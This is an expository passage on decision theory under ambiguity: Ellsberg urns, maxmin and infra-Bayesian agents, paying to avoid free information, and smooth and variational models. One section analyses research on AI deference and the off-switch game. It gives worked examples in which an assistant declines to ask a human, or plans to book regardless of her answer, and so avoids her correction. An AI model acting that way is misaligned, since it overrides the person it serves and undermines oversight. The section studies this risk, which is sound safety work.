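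Aryal and colleagues tested ambiguity with two arms whose chances of reward could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of reward. At worst it loses 0.3 per round compared with the better arm, while an agent that always chooses the first arm can lose 0.5. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one pair of endpoints, one from each arm's range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm, so the test is better evidence that a bad prior can hurt performance than that Bayesian agents do worse in general.

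They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, transparent box alone. With 10 dollars at stake in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one, the agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeded 0.55, which is the best policy. But the program was given the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and made no updates.

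The most informative experiment was a two-armed bandit with a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent did not know which was which. In a risky world, the arm with the higher probability of reward could also lose the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky and reasoned from the worst case. The Bayesian agents started with a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01 that the world was risky. Some were greedy, always choosing the arm with the higher expected reward. Others used Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acting as if it were true.

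| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Prior chance of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
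| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the correct prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian. Choosing the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret each round, so the agent chose that arm 99 times because it kept guarding against a trap that was rarely present.

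The size of the Bayesian failure also depends on how wrong the prior was. The regret figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm had a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, which lowers the arm's expected reward by 10 in a risky world. A greedy Bayesian that has learned which arm gives more reward will therefore avoid the trapped arm if it puts the chance of a risky world above 4 percent. The prior of 0.01 is below that threshold, but a Bayesian that started at 0.1 or 0.5 would have been cautious too.

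Aryal and colleagues describe their program as a proof of concept, limited to small sets of hypotheses and finitely many outcomes. All their baselines are Bayesian agents with a single prior. A test of the added constant would need a maxmin agent that updates prior by prior as a baseline, and a problem, like the urn, where the two rules disagree.

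## Planning around future choices and refusing information

A maxmin agent can also keep both its original set of priors and consequentialism, and accept that its preferences will change. In the urn, it then prefers blue-or-green before the message and red-or-green after "not green". Theorists distinguish three ways to act on such changing preferences. In naive choice, the agent adopts the plan it likes best now and does not foresee abandoning it. In sophisticated choice, the agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan that it will carry out. In resolute choice, the agent carries out the plan that was best at the start, even when it now prefers a different one.

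### Three ways to act on changing preferences

Suppose the agent will hear whether the ball is green and then choose between the two bets. The fourth column of the table gives the value of what the agent will actually do, judged by its initial preferences.

| Agent | Plan before the message | Choice after "not green" | Initial value of what it will do | Most it would pay to avoid the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
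| Naive | Blue or green | Red or green | 1/2 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Red or green | Red or green | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Resolute | Blue or green | Blue or green | 2/3 | 0 |

The naive agent expects to keep to its plan, so it sees no reason to avoid the message. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that such an agent can end up with something worse in every state than an option it turned down. The agent that paid one fee to exchange red-or-green for blue-or-green, and another to change back, was naive in this sense.

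The sophisticated agent avoids this loss by working backwards. It first uses its updated priors to find what it will choose after each message. It then treats those choices as fixed and compares its current options using its original set of priors. Since hearing the message lowers the value of its plan from 2/3 to 1/2, it would give up as much as 1/6 to bet before the message arrives. It would give up the same amount to bind itself, for example by instructing someone else to back blue on its behalf.

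Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, compare this agent to Odysseus, who would most like to sail past the sirens untied and stay on board. He knows their song would make him jump into the sea, so he has his crew tie him to the mast.

The resolute agent follows its plan even after hearing the message. After "not green", it prefers red, which it values at 2/5, but it bets on blue as planned, which it values at 1/3. By its current preferences, it gives up 1/15 in value. Agents that update by Hanany and Klibanoff's rules differ in that their later preferences support the plan. Both kinds of agent let green's payoff affect a choice made after green is ruled out.

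Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe that dependence as a sunk-cost error. In the urn, suppose green pays 1 if the agent has paid a price S in advance, and nothing otherwise. If the agent pays, its best plan is to bet on blue, which is worth 2/3 − S. If it does not pay, its best plan is to bet on red, which is worth 1/3. It therefore pays if S is less than 1/3. A resolute agent that then hears "not green" bets on blue if the price was 0.30 and on red if it was 0.35. At that point the two situations differ only by a payment that the agent cannot recover and a prize that it cannot win. A defender can reply that the payment bought a hedge and so changed the whole bet, which is the same defence given for non-consequentialist updating.

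### Good's theorem and the step that fails

The sophisticated agent's willingness to pay for ignorance conflicts with a well-known result about expected utility. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected utility maximiser never does worse, in expectation, by hearing free information before it chooses. If p is its prior and the message will reveal which of E₁, …, Eₙ is true, then

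Σ p(Eᵢ) · max over f of E_p[u(f) | Eᵢ] ≥ max over f of E_p[u(f)].

The left side is the value of hearing the message and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Let f be the best act without the message. Its expected utility is the average of its conditional expected utilities. An agent that hears the message can still choose f every time, or switch whenever another act is better, so the left side is at least as large as the right. It is strictly larger if some possible message would make another act better than f.

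For instance, suppose an agent with the single prior b = 1/4 may bet on any one colour. Without the message, its best bet is green, which wins with probability 5/12. If it is first told whether the ball is green, it bets on green when it hears "green" and wins for certain. When it hears "not green", it bets on red and wins with probability 4/7. Its overall chance of winning with the message is 5/12 · 1 + 7/12 · 4/7 = 3/4.

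The theorem rests on several assumptions.

- The agent maximises expected utility under a single prior.
- It is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act.
- The message is free, which means that it costs nothing and changes neither the available acts nor the utility of any outcome. A friend who reveals the end of a novel does not give free information in this sense, as Bradley and Steele point out, because the reader will enjoy the book less.
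- The possible messages form a partition, and the agent's choice is not correlated with the true state.

The maxmin agent in the urn example violates only the first assumption. Without the message, it chooses blue-or-green. After either message, it will choose a bet that it then considers at least as good as blue-or-green. If the agent had a single prior, averaging these comparisons would show that, by its present preferences, hearing the message is at least as good as not hearing it. With a set of priors, the lowest average of a bet's conditional values can be below the bet's present value. For blue-or-green, the lowest average is 4/9 and the present value is 2/3.

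If the set is rectangular for the message, the lowest average for every act equals that act's present value, so Good's argument works again. An agent with the rectangular hull values its best course at 1/2 with or without the message, so it would pay nothing to avoid the message.

Good's theorem implies that learning is worthwhile for a Bayesian with any one of a maxmin agent's priors, but only if the Bayesian also uses that prior to make the later choice. The maxmin agent will instead make that choice by the worst case over the whole set, so the theorem does not show that she should choose to learn. Bradley and Steele consider the argument that she should, because learning is worthwhile under each prior taken alone. In the urn, the agent will back red after "not green", although blue is the better bet under the prior with b = 1/2. Under that prior, the informed course has a 1/2 chance of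 winning and the uninformed one 2/3. Under priors with b below 1/3, red is the better bet and the message is worth having, but the maxmin rule evaluates the informed course by the prior that gives it the lowest expected utility.

### Dilation

In the urn example, only the message "not green" creates a problem, but in other cases every possible message does. Let X be a fair coin and Y a coin with an unknown chance θ of landing heads, which may be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses both independently. The agent can choose either a bet that pays 1 if X landed heads or a sure 0.4. The agent prefers the bet because it is worth 1/2.

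Now suppose the agent will first hear whether the two coins match. The probability of a match is 1/2 · θ + 1/2 · (1 − θ) = 1/2 for every θ. By Bayes' rule,

P(X heads | match) = θ

P(X heads | no match) = 1 − θ.

Both of these probabilities can be anything from 0 to 1, because θ can. If the coins match, a bet that X landed heads is also a bet that Y landed heads. If they do not match, it is a bet that Y landed tails. The agent knows nothing about Y, so either message lowers the bet's value from 1/2 to 0, and the agent takes the sure 0.4. A sophisticated agent foresees this and would pay up to 0.1 not to hear whether the coins match.

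This widening of a probability's range under every possible message is called dilation. A Bayesian who gives Y a probability of 1/2 for heads would find the message irrelevant to X. For the maxmin agent, the message is a clue it can't interpret, because it doesn't know whether a match makes heads on X more or less likely.

The set of priors in this example links the chance of heads after a match to the chance after a mismatch, since the two always sum to 1. Making the set rectangular breaks this link by adding priors under which X is certain to have landed tails after either message, so a bet on a fair coin is worth 0 even before the message arrives. The agent is then consistent, because it takes the sure 0.4 whether or not it hears the message. But it would also take a sure 0.01 over the bet, although it knows the coin is fair.

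Bradley and Steele's example has two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the 20 marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent does not know how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin decides which urn a marble is drawn from, and a bet gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before the agent learns which urn was chosen, the bet has an expected value of 1. Afterward, the expected value may be anything from −1 to 3, so a maxmin agent declines the bet. It would therefore pay any amount less than 1 to avoid learning. Not learning is better under every prior in the agent's set, because each gives the bet an expected value of 1 and the agent would refuse the bet after learning.

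Bradley and Steele think dilation is not a good enough reason to abandon prior-by-prior updating, and they look for a better decision rule instead. Other theorists might blame the update rule.

### Whether refusing information is irrational

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that aversion to information, which most economists would call "absurd or irrational", counts against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. The paper's 2008 draft bases this charge on a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational for a person if she would not regret it after someone analysed it for her without giving her any new facts. People who judge two claims together more likely than one of them alone fail the test, because they see their mistake once someone explains it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect a person with Ellsberg's preferences to be just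 as embarrassed when she sees that she would pay not to look at evidence. They add that theorists introduced ambiguity to model a lack of reliable information, so one would expect information to be especially valuable under it.

They anticipate the reply that the agent is only committing itself, as people often have good reason to do. A player in a game may commit to influence an opponent, and a smoker may flush away his cigarettes because he can't argue himself out of a craving. They answer that a set of priors is a model the agent built to help it think, and that the agent can change it if it dislikes the results. They think the typical choices in Ellsberg's experiment come from a habit that protects people when an opponent can rig the odds, and that people misapply this habit to an urn nobody can rig.

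In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi accepts the test but disagrees with the conclusion drawn from it. He agrees that naive choice is irrational but defends sophisticated choice, which he calls consistent planning. He mainly argues that refusing the message does not reveal a dislike of information. Hearing the message informs the agent but also lets its later preferences determine the choice, while declining it lets the agent carry out its present plan. Similarly, someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a sure 2 does not necessarily enjoy risk, because the gamble also has a higher average payoff. To find out whether an agent dislikes information, one has to compare options that differ only in information.

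If the agent can commit itself to any plan, information can't hurt it, because it can still commit to a plan that ignores the message, and it gains plans that use it. The table shows three choices about the urn. In each, the agent chooses from the same bets with or without the message. The last column assumes sophisticated choice.

| Available bets | No message | Message, with commitment | Message, without commitment |
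|---|---|---|---|
| Red-or-green, or blue-or-green | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Red-or-green, or blue alone | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Any one colour | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The first row is the familiar problem. Both bets win on green, so the message adds nothing useful and the agent only loses its ability to commit. The second row adapts an example of Siniscalchi's. An agent that hears the message and can commit will bet on blue after "not green" and on red-or-green after "green". This plan is worth 1/6 more than the agent could get without the message, but an agent that cannot commit loses exactly that gain. In the third row, the message is worth having even without commitment. The agent bets on green when it hears "green" and on red otherwise, which raises its value from 1/3 to 1/2. The same agent, with the same priors, would therefore give up some utility to avoid the message in the first problem and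 to hear it in the third.

Siniscalchi also rejects the comparison with the smoker. He argues that theorists should study the preferences a person keeps after careful thought, and that someone who disliked what her model recommended would already have dropped it. If she keeps preferences that change with the message, he thinks calling them embarrassing just expresses the critic's own taste for dynamic consistency.

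His first argument succeeds, because the table shows that the agent refuses the information for the value of commitment and not because it dislikes information as such. His second argument leaves the dispute open, because whether people would keep such preferences after seeing their consequences is partly an empirical question. The two cases of commitment also differ, since the smoker regards his later craving as an interference, whereas the maxmin agent expects its later self to apply the same rule it uses now. However, Al-Najjar and Weinstein's remedy also has a drawback, because an agent that revises its model by adopting a single prior gives up its preference for known odds. After reflecting on both options, the agent might decide to keep that preference and sometimes pay to avoid information.

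In another reply in the same journal issue, *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) concedes more, agreeing that theories of ambiguity aversion have not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational. He proposes that a rational agent should aim for robust choices, which he argues depend on context and may legitimately violate standard consistency conditions. In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) acknowledge that Gilboa and Schmeidler exposed a weakness in Bayesian theory, which does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how an agent should form them.

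Bradley and Steele present the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, a rational agent may have a set of priors, and every plausible decision rule for such an agent permits paying to avoid free evidence. They find the first claim hard to give up, because a sensible person who thought some evidence was unhelpful would ignore it rather than pay to avoid it. A resolute agent can ignore evidence in this way, but a sophisticated maxmin agent can't, since it knows it will act on whatever it hears.

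Bradley and Steele distinguish between allowing the payment and requiring it. They favour a permissive rule that rejects an option only if another is better under every prior. In the example with the marbles, this rule allows the agent either to bet or to decline after it learns which urn was chosen. The committee member who is certain that all the black marbles are in urn X therefore expects learning to be worth anything from −1/2 to 3/2, depending on what the committee later does. Paying a small fee δ to avoid learning is worth 1 − δ, which lies within that range, so the rule excludes neither option. Bradley and Steele prove that the rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, and note that, by earlier results, no rule for sets of priors can do better. But the permissive rule doesn't require Ellsberg's preferences either. Red is a better bet than blue only under priors with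 b below 1/3, so the agent may choose either one.

An agent with many priors may still value evidence in a weaker sense. Galanis calls information weakly valuable if the agent would accept some mixture of having it and not having it in place of certainly not having it. He proves that ambiguity aversion is compatible with this condition, but the agent in the urn example does not meet it. A lottery that lets the agent hear the message with probability a is worth 2/3 − a/6 to it, which for every positive a is less than the 2/3 it gets from certainly not hearing the message. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, proves that agents with many priors defer to their better-informed selves under a principle he calls S-Trust. An agent can satisfy this principle and still pay to avoid evidence in a particular decision.

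Expected utility maximisers can also have reason to refuse free information if they are unsure how they will respond to it. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, gives the example of a teacher who prefers not to know whose paper he is grading, because he might give too much weight to the student's earlier marks. So a refusal does not by itself show that an agent is irrational. But the example gives defenders of maxmin only limited help, because the teacher refuses information he may misuse, while the maxmin agent refuses it even though it expects to follow its own rule correctly.

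### Experiments on avoiding information

People sometimes assign a negative value to information in the circumstances that these theories predict. In *A Test of Information Aversion*, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020) reported what they describe as the first experimental test of the value of information under uncertainty. Their participants were averse to information that was truthful and unambiguous. The journal version, *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion* (Pasichnichenko and Kops), reported negative values when the information made it impossible to hedge against ambiguity. The message "not green" has this effect in the urn example, because green hedges blue until the agent hears it.

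They also found that the value people placed on information was correlated with their aversion to ambiguity. Neither a dislike of complicated problems nor ambiguity about the information's reliability could explain the results.

These findings bear on whether people anticipate their future choices, which Bleichrodt and colleagues' experiment left open because its participants did not know they would choose again. A purely naive agent would see no reason to avoid the message, so a negative value for the message suggests that at least some people foresee its effect on them. But a person might simply dislike facing an ambiguous choice, so the negative value does not show that people plan by backward induction. Some other theories of ambiguity aversion make the same prediction, so the result does not favour maxmin over them.

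### Deference by artificial agents

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) applies the limits of Good's theorem to whether an artificial agent would let people switch it off. He criticises the off-switch game, a model from Hadfield-Menell et al. (2017) in which a robot can take an action, do nothing, or defer by proposing the action to a human, who approves or rejects it. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know how much the action would bring her.

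In one example, an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, while doing nothing brings 0. Booking outright therefore has an expected utility of 10. If the assistant asks first, Alice will approve with probability 0.6, and her average utility in those cases is 30, so asking has an expected utility of 0.6 · 30 = 18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human approves exactly the actions that don't harm her, a robot that maximises expected utility never does worse by deferring. It does strictly better if it thinks the action might help or harm her.

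Neth gives two reasons why a robot might not defer, one of which is that it might not value learning. Good's theorem requires an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule, and an artificial agent may not meet either condition. Exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, so a real system can at best approximate it, and a system that understood its own limits would give some probability to updating wrongly. However small that probability is, there is some decision in which maximising expected utility requires refusing free information.

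The other reason is that the human's answer may be misleading. Suppose the assistant now thinks that Alice's utility lies between −10 and 90, so that booking outright is worth 40. With a fully reliable answer, asking is worth 0.9 · 45 = 40.5. If the answer is wrong with probability ε, asking and obeying is worth

0.9 · (1 − ε) · 45 − 0.1 · ε · 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

which is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent. The assistant still satisfies Good's theorem, because hearing the answer would do no harm if it could then book anyway. But to defer is to give up that option. At ε = 0.02, the assistant would gladly listen to Alice and then book whatever she said.

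Neth's numerical examples all concern an agent that maximises expected utility. He mentions that agents with sets of priors may also not value learning, citing Bradley and Steele, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein, but he does not work through a maxmin example.

In the original game, a maxmin robot would defer. If the human always answers correctly, deferring yields the action's utility when that is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is at least as good as acting or doing nothing in every state. Deferring therefore has at least as high an expected utility under every prior, and so at least as high a minimum across priors. Replacing expected utility with maxmin does not by itself undermine the theorem.

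The result can change if the reliability of the answer is ambiguous. Suppose that booking brings 1 if Alice likes the hotel and 0 if she does not, and that doing nothing brings 0.4. The assistant gives "she likes it" a probability of 1/2. Whatever her preference, her answer is correct with some unknown probability between 0.5 and 0.9. After "yes", the probability that she likes the hotel is at least 0.5, so a maxmin assistant books. After "no", that probability may be as low as 0.1, so the assistant does nothing. In the worst case, asking is worth 1/2 · 0.5 + 1/2 · 0.4 = 0.45. Booking without asking is worth 0.5, so a sophisticated maxmin assistant would rather not ask, and would give up as much as 0.05 in expected payoff to avoid hearing the answer. A Bayesian assistant would never give up any payoff to avoid it. If it gave her answer a 0.7 chance of being correct, asking would be worth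 0.55, and if it gave only 0.5, it could listen and book regardless.

So ambiguity can make a maxmin agent avoid asking, but this example works only if the answer is unreliable, the set of priors is not rectangular with respect to it, and the agent uses sophisticated choice. How often a real system would meet all three conditions is unknown. Neth grants only for the sake of argument that AI agents follow decision rules of this kind, and notes that nothing in current systems obviously corresponds to one.

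A referee suggested to Neth that if agents with unusual decision rules are risky, people should not build them. Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want such agents to share their attitudes. He also argues that rare failures matter, since a single refusal to defer could have irreversible effects and the original model was meant to prove safety. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) find that uncertainty about the human's utility is necessary for an AI system to leave its off-switch alone, though Neth's cases show that such uncertainty is not sufficient.

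Making the agent value information would not close the gap either. In the hotel example, a resolute maxmin assistant has no reason to avoid Alice's answer, because it can plan in advance to book regardless of what she says. That plan is the best available, with a value of 0.5, so the assistant would ask her and then book even if she said no.

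## Other rules for combining several probability models

A maxmin agent reverses its plan in the urn because its worst prior changes when the message arrives. Galanis proved that any consequentialist agent with both of Ellsberg's preferences has the same problem, whatever rule produces those preferences, even one that draws on all the priors. Other rules can still differ from maxmin in how much sensitivity to ambiguity they keep and in what they require of the agent's beliefs.

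### Averaging the priors

The simplest alternative gives each prior p a weight w(p), with weights that sum to 1, and values an act at

V(f) = Σ w(p) · E_p[u(f)], summed over the priors.

This equals the expected utility of f under the average prior Σ w(p) · p, so the agent behaves as if it had one prior. If it gives weight 9/20 to b = 1/6 and 11/20 to b = 1/2, the average b is 0.35. The agent then prefers blue to red whether or not green pays, so it has only one of Ellsberg's preferences.

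The agent is consistent if it also updates the weights, multiplying each prior's weight by the probability that prior gave the message and then rescaling. After "not green", the weights become about 0.33 and 0.67, and blue has probability 0.51, so the agent keeps its plan. If it updated the two priors but not the weights, red would have probability 0.52 and the agent would switch, so an agent that is indifferent to ambiguity can also reverse its plan.

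### The smooth ambiguity model

In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed transforming each expected utility before averaging:

V(f) = Σ w(p) · φ( E_p[u(f)] ).

The function φ is increasing, and if it is a straight line, the rule reduces to weighted averaging. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes acts whose expected utility varies from prior to prior, much as a concave utility function makes an agent dislike risk. Economists often find the rule easier to use than maxmin because its values change smoothly with the payoffs.

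Let φ be the square root, and let b = 1/6 and b = 1/2 have equal weight. A bet on red is then worth 0.577 and a bet on blue 0.558, while a bet on blue-or-green is worth 0.816 and a bet on red-or-green 0.810, so the agent has both of Ellsberg's preferences. After learning that the ball is not green, the agent updates the priors and the weights by Bayes' rule. Red is now worth 0.7015 and blue 0.7006, so the agent bets on red in both problems, which breaks its plan to bet on blue when green pays 1.

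*Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) gives a similar example with a larger reversal. It spreads the weight evenly over all values of b from 0 to 2/3, sets the prize at 100 and uses φ(x) = ln(1 + x). At first, blue-or-green is worth 4.21 and red-or-green 4.17, but after the agent learns "not green", they are worth 3.69 and 3.98. The agent updates each prior but leaves the weights unchanged, which accounts for most of the later gap. With Bayesian weights, the values would be about 3.84 and 3.89, so the reversal would still occur but be smaller.

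Their main theorem states when a smooth agent can be both consistent and consequentialist under one fixed schedule. It assumes that φ is strictly concave and three times differentiable, that one of two messages will arrive, and that each message leaves at least two possible states. (The message "green" leaves only one, so the theorem does not cover the urn, though Galanis's argument does.) Apart from a technical condition on the weights, such an agent must fall under one of three cases.

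- The value of an act splits into a separate part for each message, α · V₁(f) + (1 − α) · V₂(f), with a fixed α. Savochkin and colleagues describe this as having no ambiguity about the message.
- The priors disagree about how likely each message is but agree about everything after it.
- φ is exponential, φ(z) = −k · e^(−γz) + c, and the weights meet a further condition.

Only in the last case can the agent face ambiguity both about the message and about what follows it. The agent must then be surer of what follows a likelier message. Independence between beliefs about the message and beliefs about later events, which one might expect by analogy with rectangular sets, is not enough. In one of Savochkin and colleagues' examples, the first message has probability 1/3 or 2/3, with equal weight. If it is 1/3, the first of the two remaining states has a conditional probability of 1/3 or 2/3, also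 with equal weight. If it is 2/3, that conditional probability is 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. What happens after a message affects expected utility in proportion to the message's probability, and an exponential φ makes the agent more cautious about larger variations in expected utility. Without the narrower spread of conditional probabilities after the likelier message, the agent would rank the same two acts differently depending on how likely the message was.

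Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji took another route in 2009 and defined the present value by working backwards:

V(f) = Σ w(m) · φ( Σ m(Eᵢ) · φ⁻¹(Vᵢ(f)) ),

where the outer sum runs over possible probabilities m for the messages and Vᵢ(f) is the smooth value of f after message Eᵢ. This recursive agent is always consistent and consequentialist under its schedule. In the urn it does so by ranking red and blue the same way in both problems, so it loses one of Ellsberg's preferences. There is also a cost that maxmin does not have. A maxmin agent that works backwards is still a maxmin agent at the start, with a rectangular set of priors. The recursive smooth agent usually has no smooth representation at the start, except in the cases that the theorem lists.

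Hanany and Klibanoff extended their approach to the smooth model, also in 2009. Their rule multiplies each prior's Bayesian weight by φ′(E_p[u(g)]) / φ′(E_p[u(g) | E]), where g is the plan and φ′ is the slope of φ. In the square root example, Bayes' rule alone gives b = 1/2 a weight of 0.625 after "not green". Their rule raises this weight to 0.69 if green would have paid 1 and lowers it to 0.56 if green would have paid nothing. In the first problem, blue is worth 0.714 and red 0.689. In the second, red is worth 0.713 and blue 0.688. The agent carries out both plans but gives up consequentialism, as under their rules for maxmin.

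### Weighing the worst case and the best

Alpha-maxmin, which goes back to a proposal by Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, gives some credit to the best case:

V(f) = α · min over p in P of E_p[u(f)] + (1 − α) · max over p in P of E_p[u(f)].

With the original set of priors for the urn, red is worth 1/3, blue 1/2 − α/3, blue-or-green 2/3, and red-or-green 5/6 − α/3. The agent has both of Ellsberg's preferences (red over blue, and blue-or-green over red-or-green) if α exceeds 1/2, and the reverse of both if α is below 1/2. After "not green", prior-by-prior updating makes red worth 2/3 − 4α/15 and blue 3/5 − 4α/15, so red is worth 1/15 more for every α. A cautious agent (α above 1/2) therefore breaks its plan to back blue when green pays 1, and an optimistic agent (α below 1/2) breaks its plan to back blue when green pays nothing.

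A rectangular set does not solve the problem here. Suppose an agent with α = 1/2 uses the rectangular hull from the urn example and can choose either a bet on red or a payment of 0.55 if the ball is not green. Beforehand, the bet has a worst case of 1/5 and a best case of 5/9, so it is worth 0.378, while the payment is worth 0.367. After the agent learns "not green", the bet is worth 0.533 and the payment 0.55, so the agent switches to the payment. The initial best case for the bet combines the highest chance of "not green" with the highest chance of red given "not green", and the worst case combines the lowest of each. An agent that weighed the extremes separately at each step would also give some weight to a high chance of one with a low chance of the other.

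Beissner, Lin and Riedel (2020), in *Dynamically consistent alpha‐maxmin expected utility*, note that the alpha-maxmin rule is dynamically inconsistent for nontrivial values of α and derive a recursive version that is consistent. In the example, weighting the worst and best cases at each step makes the bet worth 0.533 · 2/3 = 0.356 beforehand. This is less than the payment's value of 0.367, so the agent plans to take the payment and later takes it. In continuous time, their recursive rule mixes the worst and best cases over each infinitesimal step.

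Optimism can also reduce an agent's earnings while it is learning. In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) simulated agents that repeatedly bet on a coin of unknown bias. Of the rules for sets of priors that they and earlier researchers had tried on this task, the mixture that put 3/4 of the weight on the best case did best. It roughly matched a Bayesian with a uniform prior when the coin was moderately biased, but earned less when the bias was extreme. Suppose that 8 of 9 tosses have landed heads and that a bet paying 1 costs 0.7 on heads and 0.3 on tails. The Bayesian gives heads a probability of 0.82 and bets on it. The other agent's probabilities for heads range from 0.08 to 0.98, and it bets on tails because that bet is cheap and has a 0.92 chance of winning in the best case. Its initial set included priors weighted heavily toward heads and others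 weighted heavily toward tails, so part of the loss comes from the width of the set.

### Penalising implausible priors

Under maxmin a prior is either in the set or out of it. Variational preferences, which Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini introduced in 2006, let the agent take some priors more seriously than others:

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + c(p) }.

The lowest value of the penalty c(p) is 0. A prior with a large penalty affects an act's value only if the act's expected utility under that prior is very low. Maxmin is the special case in which c is 0 on P and infinite elsewhere.

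For the urn, suppose the penalty is 3(b − 1/3)² for priors that give red 1/3, and infinite for all others. The value of blue is lowest at b = 1/6, where it is 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4. The value of red-or-green is lowest at b = 1/2, where it is 1/2 + 1/12 = 7/12. Red and blue-or-green are still worth 1/3 and 2/3. The agent therefore has both of Ellsberg's preferences, and Galanis's argument applies again.

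Working backwards shows what consistency requires. If the agent has a penalty c₀ on its beliefs about the message and a penalty cᵢ on its beliefs after each message, substituting the later values into the present one gives

c(p) = c₀(m) + Σ m(Eᵢ) · cᵢ( p(· | Eᵢ) ),

where m contains the probabilities p gives to the messages. The penalty on a whole model must be the penalty on its first step plus the average penalty on what follows. With penalties of only 0 and infinity, this is the condition that the set be rectangular.

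Relative entropy has exactly this form. Hansen and Sargent's ball of models is not rectangular, but if the agent instead pays a penalty of θ · d(p, r) for departing from a reference model r, it is consistent and consequentialist under every schedule. The price becomes clear when one solves for the minimum, which is

V(f) = −θ · log Σ r(s) · e^(−u(f(s))/θ), summed over all states s.

This rule ranks acts in the same order as expected utility with the prior r and a more concave utility function. The agent therefore ranks bets on colours by their probability under r and cannot have both of Ellsberg's preferences. It still prefers known odds in the sense that it values a bet on a colour less than a lottery whose known chance of winning equals that colour's probability under r. If r gives each colour 1/3 and θ is 1, the bet on red is worth 0.237, while the lottery is worth 1/3.

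### Why consistency favours constant attitudes

The exponential φ and the entropy penalty share a property with maxmin: adding a fixed amount of utility to every outcome raises the value by that amount. In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026) derive this property from two main assumptions. Their agent consumes at every date and faces a new shock each period, like a draw from a new Ellsberg urn.

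- The agent's preferences are monotone. If one plan gives at least as much discounted utility as another in every state, the agent finds it at least as good.
- The agent's preferences are recursive. They are dynamically consistent, do not depend on past consumption, and do not change when the agent postpones both consumption and the resolution of uncertainty by one period.

Given some standard background axioms, such an agent has two certainty equivalents, which are functions that convert an uncertain utility into an equally good sure one. I₀ applies to the whole future and I₊₁ only to the next shock. Both must satisfy I(x + k) = I(x) + k for any constant k. The agent then has constant absolute ambiguity aversion, which means that being better off does not change how cautious it is. The smooth agent with a square root lacks this property. It values the bet on blue the same as a sure 0.311,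 but adding 1 to every payoff raises that sure amount to 1.328 rather than 1.311.

The proof obtains this property from the assumption about postponement. Putting the same first period in front of two plans adds the same utility to both, and the agent must not change its ranking. Marinacci and colleagues then derive an equation that they call generalized rectangularity:

I₀( Σ βᵗ · u(hₜ) ) = β · I₊₁( s ↦ (1/β) · I₀( Σ βᵗ · u(hₜˢ) ) ), where both sums are over dates t ≥ 1.

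Here hₜ is consumption at date t, hₜˢ is the same consumption once the first shock is known to be s, and β is the discount factor. The left side gives the value of the future in one step, while the right side combines its values after each possible shock. If I₀ and I₊₁ are ordinary expectations, the equation is the law of iterated expectations. If they are minimums over sets of priors, the equation holds only if the set is rectangular.

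The equation also suggests a test of dynamic consistency. An experimenter could estimate u, β and I₀ from a person's choices, then check whether any I₊₁ solves the equation. If one does, and I₀ has the constant-attitude property, the person's preferences are dynamically consistent. That property alone is not enough, since alpha-maxmin has it but fails the analogous two-stage condition in the example with the sure 0.55.

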